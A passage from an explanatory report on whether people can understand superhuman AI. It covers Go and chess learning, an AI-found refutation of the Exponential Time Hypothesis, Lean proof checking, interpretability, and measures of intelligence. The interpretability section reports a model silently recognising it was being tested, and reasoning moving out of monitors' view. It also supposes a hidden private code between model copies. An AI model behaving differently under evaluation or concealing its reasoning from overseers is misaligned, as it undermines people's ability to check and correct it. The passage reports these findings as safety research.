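These are real games played across a whole profession, so they are better evidence of lasting change than a few dozen puzzles. But the study measures the quality of moves, which a player can improve by memorising a program's recommendations. The rise in new moves is some evidence against pure copying, since a memorised move is new only the first time someone plays it, though a player could get a new move from the program before every game. Anything else that changed in professional Go at the same time could also have contributed, and Shin and colleagues say only that the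 programs "may have" had this effect.

Neither study suggests that people caught up with the programs. A player can learn a great deal from a program and still be unable to improve on its play, as human-computer chess teams eventually found.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test than a board game, because AI systems now produce proofs that are new to everyone. A striking 2026 proof concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "x or y or not z" with "and", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

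In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If so, a better algorithm might lower the constant in the exponent, but not below c. Researchers have since proved that many other problems are also hard if the hypothesis is true.

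OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and published a machine-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the result two days later on a blog, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O( ) notation hides constants, and the first factor grows too slowly to matter. In the second factor, the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n. This multiplier shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, which makes the hypothesis false.

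The multiplier shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constants ignored, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and has fallen only to a half when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm would start to beat trying every possibility at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a threshold OpenAI's paper did not give. On any input that fits in the memory of any computer, the algorithm just tries every possibility. So people gained knowledge but no practical tool, and the result is worth little to anyone who does not understand it.

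Researchers began to understand it quickly. By the time of Fortnow's post, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that was easier to follow but gave up the best possible bound. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also has a consequence for how fast an ordinary computer can imitate one that guesses correctly.

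A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs.

Simplifying a proof is good evidence of understanding, since it requires knowing which parts the proof needs. Another sign is knowing where a method stops helping. Fortnow explained that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

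For this result, people produced their own versions of a machine's proof within days. Mazor and Pass relied on an AI, which they needed only a chat window to use. This fits Deutsch's view that people can enlarge their understanding with machines.

### Knowing that a proof is right

In the same post, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". This was reasonable because OpenAI had supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Like the interactive proofs in the previous section, this check can show that a claim is true without giving anyone an intuition for why.

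Even the first part takes care. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3

This statement is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful. It would never accept a proof of it, but the same kind of mistake could turn a hard theorem into one that is easy to prove.

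A specialist would spot this example at a glance, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A Xena post reports that stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

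The Lean file may also state something other than the headline result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider read the Lean statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Checking the statement is much less work than following the proof, but a person who understands the subject has to do it.

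The kernel can have faults too, and AI agents found several in 2026. In response, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced additional checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own soundness. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. AI is thus helping to check AI, but users can run several independent checkers, and a false proof would have to pass every one they run.

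Mathematicians now often check a proof by machine before they understand it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), written by the creator of con-leche, describes how mathematicians rushed to run an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, through con-leche when the proof appeared in Lean in November 2026. Traditionally, experts became sure of a proof by working through it, so they came to understand it at about the same time. Now they can be sure of a proof the afternoon it appears and still not understand it until later.

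How soon people understand a superhuman system's results depends on how many experts are free to study them. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow wrote that the October manuscripts solved 372 major open problems, less than a tenth of those OpenAI had given the model. He thought that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades, and the field would need a while to absorb the results. Experts did start on the most important ones. By the end of the month, Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, pointed to a talk by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the October results.

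Suppose each of the 372 problems needs a month's work from one team of specialists. Thirty teams would finish in just over a year. That would be manageable if no new results arrived in the meantime, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came less than three weeks after the manuscripts. Aaronson (2026) responded that the buffet was continuing "even as we struggle to digest the previous courses". If AI keeps producing proofs faster than specialists can absorb them, the share of mathematics that somebody understands will fall, even if people are capable of understanding each proof.

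### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, has started to require authors to show that they understand their work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The committee expected a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

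Every submission to STOC 2027 therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the slides, but require a human author to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

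The committee also limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity and made the papers public. Authors and reviewers may use language models. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each. The committee guessed this one would get between 1,200 and 1,600, and STOC lists 1,665.

At 25 minutes each, the videos for all these papers would run about 690 hours, or 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members. Checking whether an author understands a proof takes little work compared with checking the proof by hand. But the test is fairly easy to pass without much understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake, but arranging one would take much more effort. The committee describes all the rules as experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions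 until February 2027.

The committee's main worry is that a correct proof no speaker understands doesn't help people at a meeting learn from each other. The rules give authors a reason to try to understand their proofs, but don't make the proofs easier to understand.

### Looking inside the models

Someone could understand every proof an AI produces and still know almost nothing about how the AI found them. Interpretability researchers study how AI systems arrive at their outputs. For years, the field's most ambitious aim was to break a neural network into meaningful components and explain how they combine to produce its behaviour.

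Two leading teams have now moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Researchers increasingly need to find out why models misbehave, and reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

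These are decisions about priorities, so they don't show that a full account is impossible. But two of the teams best placed to produce one no longer focus on it.

One newer method translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at a given moment. They train one copy of the model to describe the numbers in words and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description alone. They reward the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out something important does badly.

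Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used such descriptions to look for problems. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and confirmed this with other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

The descriptions are only summaries. Suppose an internal state consists of 5,000 numbers with 8 bits each, or 40,000 bits. A 100-word description carries about 500 bits, at 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character. Much of the internal state may be redundant, but the description probably still omits a good deal of information. Training also does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which odd word choices carry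 information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is encouraging, but a reader still cannot assume that any particular sentence is true.

Such tools matter more as models put less of their thinking into words. Developers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. People could in principle have read the thoughts of Vinge's fast mind if it had written them down, but these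 models are starting to write down less of their thinking.

### Why success with narrow systems may not carry over

People have been best at confirming superhuman systems' results, less good at learning their methods, and worst at understanding their internal workings. They have confirmed some results within days and learned some methods within hours or weeks, but after years of work they still have only partial descriptions of the internal workings. This ordering will probably last, because the cases that went well had advantages that might be missing with a more general superintelligence.

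Chess, Go and mathematics all have clear standards of success. AlphaZero was trained to win games, and a proof either passes the Lean proof checker or fails. Where success is harder to define, as with an economic policy, people would also struggle to tell whether they had understood the idea behind the policy.

The people learning from these systems were also unusually close to them in ability. Three of the four grandmasters had ratings above 2700, which only a few dozen players in the world reach, and the researchers chose them partly because the new ideas might be just within their grasp. O'Donnell and the others who simplified the 3-SAT proof were experts working with familiar mathematics. These results give some support to Hanson's view that nothing in principle separates human minds from better ones, but they cover only a small part of the gap in ability he has in mind.

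AlphaZero also had no reason to mislead the people learning from it, because it had no information about them. Claude Opus 4.6, however, could sometimes detect that it was being tested, and a model that can do this might behave differently because people are trying to understand it.

Stronger systems may be easier to learn from in one respect. AlphaZero could only show its moves, so grandmasters had to work out the reasons themselves, whereas a language model can answer questions, try another example and adapt to what the student already knows. Mazor and Pass found ChatGPT invaluable for exploring possible proofs. A system that is better at mathematics may well be better at teaching it. Mathematicians can check what it teaches them, but nobody can yet check a model's account of its own thinking in the same way.

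Researchers could measure which of these effects is stronger. They could teach the same players from a series of programs, each further above human level than the last, and see whether the players improve less as the gap widens.

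## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

To test whether people learn less from programs that are further above human level, researchers would need to measure how far above it each program is. They could use Elo ratings in chess, but nobody has an equivalent for minds in general. Kurzweil writes as if one existed when he imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's.

Critics of this way of talking often run three questions together:

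1. Can anyone rank minds at all, so that it makes sense to call one more intelligent than another?
2. Is there one best ranking, or are there several that disagree?
3. Do distances on a ranking mean anything, so that one mind could be twice as intelligent as another?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply answering yes to the others. For example, a judge at a village fair can rank ten pies without being able to say that the first is twice as good as the second, and another judge may rank them differently.

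### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt to express intelligence as one number. It distils a range of expert definitions into a "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defines that ability mathematically.

They treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head is the best strategy with fair coins, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The agent's universal intelligence is:

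Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, in some chosen programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, whereas a long irregular string has a high one.
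- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and someone who answered 58 would lose the mark, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for k = 1 to 5.

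The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it does very well in one rather complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, scores highest, but no computer could run it.

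Nobody can calculate exact scores for real agents either, because no program can find K in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore describes a way to estimate the scores. The basic idea is to test the agent in many randomly generated environments and weight the results.

Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would do. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for human senses, and this is awkward for a definition of intelligence. An environment with a 100-bit program has 2⁻⁹⁰ times the weight of one with a 10-bit program, so running a hospital would count for almost nothing compared with a few trivial games. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent which does well in every simple environment, without knowing beforehand which one it is in, must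 be good at learning, which would also help it in a hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but disputes the weights because it rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

### How a change of language reverses a ranking

K depends on the programming language, because a task that needs a long program in one language may be a built-in command in another. An example with two agents and two environments, a maze and a number game, shows how this affects a ranking. Navigator earns a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the number game. Predictor earns 0.3 in the maze and 0.9 in the number game.

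Language A has built-in commands for grids, so the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the number game takes 4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and Navigator's score is:

0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2125

Language B has built-in commands for arithmetic instead. The number game now takes 2 bits and the maze takes 4, so the weights swap.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in number game | Score in language A | Score in language B |
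|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Predictor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Navigator is more intelligent in language A and Predictor is more intelligent in language B, although neither agent has changed. Real programs are far longer, but adding 1,000 bits to both programs would shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The order depends only on the difference in length, with Navigator ranking higher if the maze's program is at least one bit shorter than the number game's, and Predictor ranking higher otherwise.

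Changing the language can alter K by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Mathematicians can often ignore such a constant, but here it is in an exponent, so even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new language could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple.

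In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. They prove that some legitimate choice of weights gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total, so an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action. By choosing which action leads to hell, they can push the score of AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, as close to zero as they like. Under another choice of weights, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

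These examples are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt to do so by finding the languages that other languages can most easily imitate. It failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another approach is to require a short translator between the chosen language and some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard.

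With an ordinary language, the formula would probably still rank a capable general learner far above Deep Blue. But it cannot settle close comparisons between agents with different strengths, which are the ones people argue about, because the result depends on the language chosen, much as students' exam rankings depend on how many marks are given for algebra and how many for essays.

### Kelly's objection to the ladder

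The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. He writes that people picture intelligence as if it were loudness, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius further up and a superintelligence louder still. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. But every living species has been evolving for equally long, and biologists now draw the family tree as a disc, with humans on the rim beside cockroaches and clams.

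Kelly thinks intelligence is a bundle of abilities, which differ from one kind of mind to another. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. He lists eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports ranking them by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

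The animal examples are a good argument against a complete ranking, but the conclusion is too strong because some pairs of minds can still have a clear order. Perhaps nobody can say whether an octopus is more intelligent than a parrot, but few people doubt that both are more intelligent than a clam.

Kelly is more persuasive when he says that a mind can be strange without being superior. He expects AI to be useful mainly because it thinks differently from people, and would call it alien rather than superhuman. If he is right, some of the difficulty of understanding an AI will come from this difference rather than from greater intelligence. AlphaZero's disregard for human rules of thumb about king safety may be an example, although AlphaZero was also much stronger than the grandmasters who struggled with it.

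He also argues that no mind could be best at everything. Engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does a bit of everything will do each thing worse than a machine built for it. This is true for a fixed budget, but with a bigger budget a machine can improve in every respect at once. A modern phone, for example, is a better calculator, camera and map than the separate ones people carried in 1990.

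### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to prove Kelly's trade-off mathematically. According to them, all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally.

For example, suppose a forager knows whether two mushrooms are poisonous and has to guess about a third. Of the eight ways to label three mushrooms as poisonous or safe, exactly two fit whatever the forager knows about the first two. The third mushroom is poisonous in one and safe in the other, so any method of guessing is right half the time, even expecting the opposite of what the evidence suggests. The same is true of larger problems.

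The weakness is that the no-free-lunch theorems count every problem equally. Nearly all possible problems are random noise with nothing to learn, but real problems usually have patterns. Poisonous mushrooms, for example, tend to resemble other poisonous mushrooms. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems do not apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learning algorithms do better than others on average once simpler problems count for more.

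Experiments also suggest that very different real problems have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers into pictures and gave them to neural networks designed for image recognition. The pictures had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them. The researchers also found that language models are more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, even before any training. They argue that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, so one kind of network can learn many unrelated things. General-purpose networks have also replaced programs that experts designed for specific tasks in one area after another, which supports this argument.

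The theorems imply that one learner can be better than another only if its assumptions suit the problems it meets, so "better" always refers to some range of problems. That range can include everything that happens in a universe with regular laws, so this hardly restricts superintelligence. However, the assumptions built into human minds may not suit the whole range.

### Chollet's measure of learning

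The AI researcher François Chollet takes up this last point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at other sports, and human bodies can do things they didn't evolve for, such as climbing Everest and playing basketball. But no amount of fitness would let a person walk on Venus. He thinks human minds are similarly broad but still specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules.

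Chollet's main complaint is that AI researchers confuse intelligence with skill. A developer can buy skill at almost any task, either by building the answers in or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, each task contributes:

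value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The value is how much the person measuring cares about the task. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far the system has to go beyond its training and built-in knowledge. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it picked up while learning, both as a share of the information in a solution. The score is the average over a chosen set of tasks.

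Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 0.1 of the information they need. The first learns the rest from experience worth 0.1, while the second needs experience worth 0.9. Leaving out the factors for value and skill, the first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5 and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

A machine that consisted of a vast table with a good response to every situation would score very high on universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter state that they do not care whether an agent gets its results from a clever algorithm or from "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table". On Chollet's measure, the same machine would score close to the bottom, because it had all its answers from the start and learned nothing.

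Both rankings are reasonable, for different purposes. Performance, however acquired, matters to someone worried about what a machine could do to the world, while how the machine learns matters to someone who wants to know how it would cope with a problem nobody foresaw. This report defines superintelligence by performance, but much intellectual work consists of dealing with new problems, so a machine that learned badly would be unlikely to meet that definition.

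Researchers have turned Chollet's idea into a series of tests. In the latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player explores an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that these tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

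Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality instead, meaning how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks. They add that an average is not enough, because one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. This is sensible advice for anyone buying an AI system, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

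Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's hope for a single absolute scale for all minds. His measure could also rank Navigator above or below Predictor, depending on how much the person measuring valued mazes. But he sees no reason why human efficiency should be an upper limit, and he allows that people may one day build systems with "intelligence beyond that of humans". Someone can therefore doubt that there is one best ranking and still expect superhuman AI.

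### The missing unit

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds by intelligence, they would also need a unit and a true zero to say that one mind is a million times more intelligent than another. The Celsius scale has a unit of constant size, but its zero is only the point where water freezes, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, going from 10°C to 20°C is a rise of about 3.5 per cent.

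Measures of intelligence do not even have equal steps. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test when a friend gets 4. That person is probably better at maths, but not 50 per cent better, because a test with easier or harder questions would have produced a different ratio.

Measures that seem more natural have the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a person would take to do tasks that a given model completes half the time. The estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to these times, the step to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, as the essay points out. Measured in doublings, the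 increase was about 1.3, which sounds like ordinary progress. The models rank in the same order on both scales, and the measurements do not show which scale is proportional to capability.

The designers of a test can also change the distances between scores at will. *ARC-AGI-3* squares a player's efficiency, so a player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the marks for it. Without squaring, the player would get half.

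Universal intelligence does have a zero and definite ratios, but the ratios would be smaller than Kurzweil hopes. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so if a person scored 0.1, nothing could be ten times as intelligent. Leike and Hutter mention that it would be natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores a half. A perfect agent would then be less than twice as intelligent as the random one.

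Kurzweil's multiples come from computing, which has well-defined units. One machine can perform a million times as many operations per second as another, but nobody knows how to convert operations into intelligence. If intelligence were proportional to computing power, a million times the computing would give a million times the intelligence. If it grew with the square root, the result would be a thousand times the intelligence. If every tenfold increase in computing added one equal step, a million times the computing would add six steps, which could not be expressed as a multiple without a true zero. Intelligence increases with computing in all three cases, so evidence that bigger machines do better does not distinguish between them.

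Kurzweil has come close to the third view. When Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, he answered that intelligence is organised in levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. Exponential growth in computing would then add levels at a steady rate. In a 2000 book quoted by Legg and Hutter, he defined intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources" to achieve goals. By that definition, a person who gains a million times as much computing has more resources but is not necessarily better at using them.

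Some claims about superior minds do not need a unit of intelligence. "A million times faster" and "a million copies" both have clear meanings. People can also compare gaps roughly without measuring them. In the essay's example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though no one can say how many times larger. The gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person is surely bigger than the gap between most pairs of people.

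Intelligence may one day have a unit of measurement. Early thermometers gave different readings depending on the liquid they used, and scientists took a long time, and needed a theory of heat, to arrive at a proper scale. Until intelligence has a similar scale, "a million times more intelligent" can only mean "much more intelligent".

### Better at everything

Believers in superintelligence have a good answer to most of this, which is that they do not need a scale. Imagine a third agent, Champion, that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.95 in the number game. It does better than Navigator and Predictor in both environments, so it beats them in language A, language B and every other language. In general, if a system's score aᵢ is higher than a person's score bᵢ on every task i, then

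Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢbᵢ

for any positive weights w. People can disagree about how much each ability matters and still agree about which mind is superior. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine works in this way, since the machine has to surpass every person at every intellectual activity.

Kelly's point about many dimensions does not refute this answer. To reject it, he has to predict that no such system will exist. He predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares AIs to the machines of the industrial revolution. For every physical feat, he says, some machine can beat a person, but after 200 years no single machine can beat an average person at every feat.

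Specialised abilities may be easier to combine in minds than in bodies. A crane, a racing car and a sewing machine can't be joined into one machine that does all three jobs well, but one program can easily call another. If for every intellectual task there were some program better at it than people, a further program that recognised each task and passed it to the right specialist would be better than people at all of them. Kelly might object that this is a committee rather than one entity, but he himself says that a human mind is a society of many kinds of thinking. Recognising the task could be difficult, but Goldblum and colleagues found that trying out learning methods and picking the one that does best on test data works well even when there are many methods.

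"Everything" needs some limits. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every possible environment and better in some. Given a genius and a fool, one can construct an environment that leads them to the first point where they would act differently, then rewards the fool's choice forever and the genius's choice never. Losing there would not make the genius less intelligent, so the comparison has to be based on a list of tasks that people care about. Good's list is all human intellectual activities.

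An AI is less likely to surpass humans at every skill on a list when the list is longer. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of being ahead on each one, independently of the others. The chance that it is ahead on all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Anyone who keeps dividing human abilities into smaller pieces will probably find one that the machine lacks. This may be why most definitions of superintelligence require only superiority in virtually all intellectual work.

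### Better at most things

Once a system leads on most tasks and trails on some, the overall ranking depends on the weights again. Suppose an AI is ahead of a person by 0.2 on nine tasks and behind by 0.3 on a tenth, with all the scores on a comparable scale. If the tenth task has a share w of the total weight, the AI is ahead overall when

0.2(1 − w) > 0.3w

which means when w is below 40 per cent. Most people would say that the AI was superior. Someone whose work consisted mainly of the tenth task could reasonably disagree.

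Adding up scores also assumes that strength in one task makes up for weakness in another, which is false for the many jobs in which every step has to succeed. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an AI succeeds at nine of them 99 per cent of the time but at the tenth only 10 per cent. It completes about 9 per cent of projects. A person who succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, despite being worse at nine of the ten steps. If the AI does those nine steps and the person does the other one, they complete about 82 per cent.

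Working with a machine helps most in this situation, which resembles the experiments where dividing a task between a person and an AI gave better results than having both do all of it. The benefit depends on the gap at the tenth step and disappears if the AI's success rate there rises to 90 per cent.

A system can also be far more powerful than people while remaining worse than they are at some things. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where thousands of acorns are, but humans have far more control over what happens to the woods, and they can write down locations they need to remember. A system that was better than people at almost everything could probably find its own ways around many of its weaknesses, so people would keep an important role only where it could not.

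## What test scores show about people and AI models

Navigator and Predictor swapped places when the weights changed because each was strong where the other was weak. If minds that did well in mazes also did well at number games and every other task, the weights would hardly matter, and one number could represent a mind's overall ability. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how far people who do well on one kind of test also do well on others, and researchers now use the same methods on AI models.

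### How many scores become one dimension

Suppose a large group of students takes two verbal tests and two numerical ones. The table shows the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
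| Reading | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

A statistician first rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the students out the most. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. Here the best weights are ½ for every test, and the variance of the sum is a quarter of all 16 entries in the table added together:

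(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3) / 4 = 2.2

One number per student therefore captures 2.2/4, or 55 per cent, of the variance. It would capture 25 per cent if the tests were unrelated and 100 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. The second component, the verbal scores minus the numerical ones, captures another 25 per cent.

Factor analysis is a close relative that assumes a hidden common factor, g, behind the scores:

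score on test i = λᵢ × g + (everything specific to that test)

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which is how strongly the test reflects the common factor. If this model is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the pattern has held up across many tests and populations, and that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or g. It depends little on the choice of tests, since the factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. It also predicts education, performance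 at work and health.

It is less clear what g is. Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical summary of test scores and as something in the brain that causes people to do well on the tests. Spearman thought of the cause as mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed and a particular network of brain regions.

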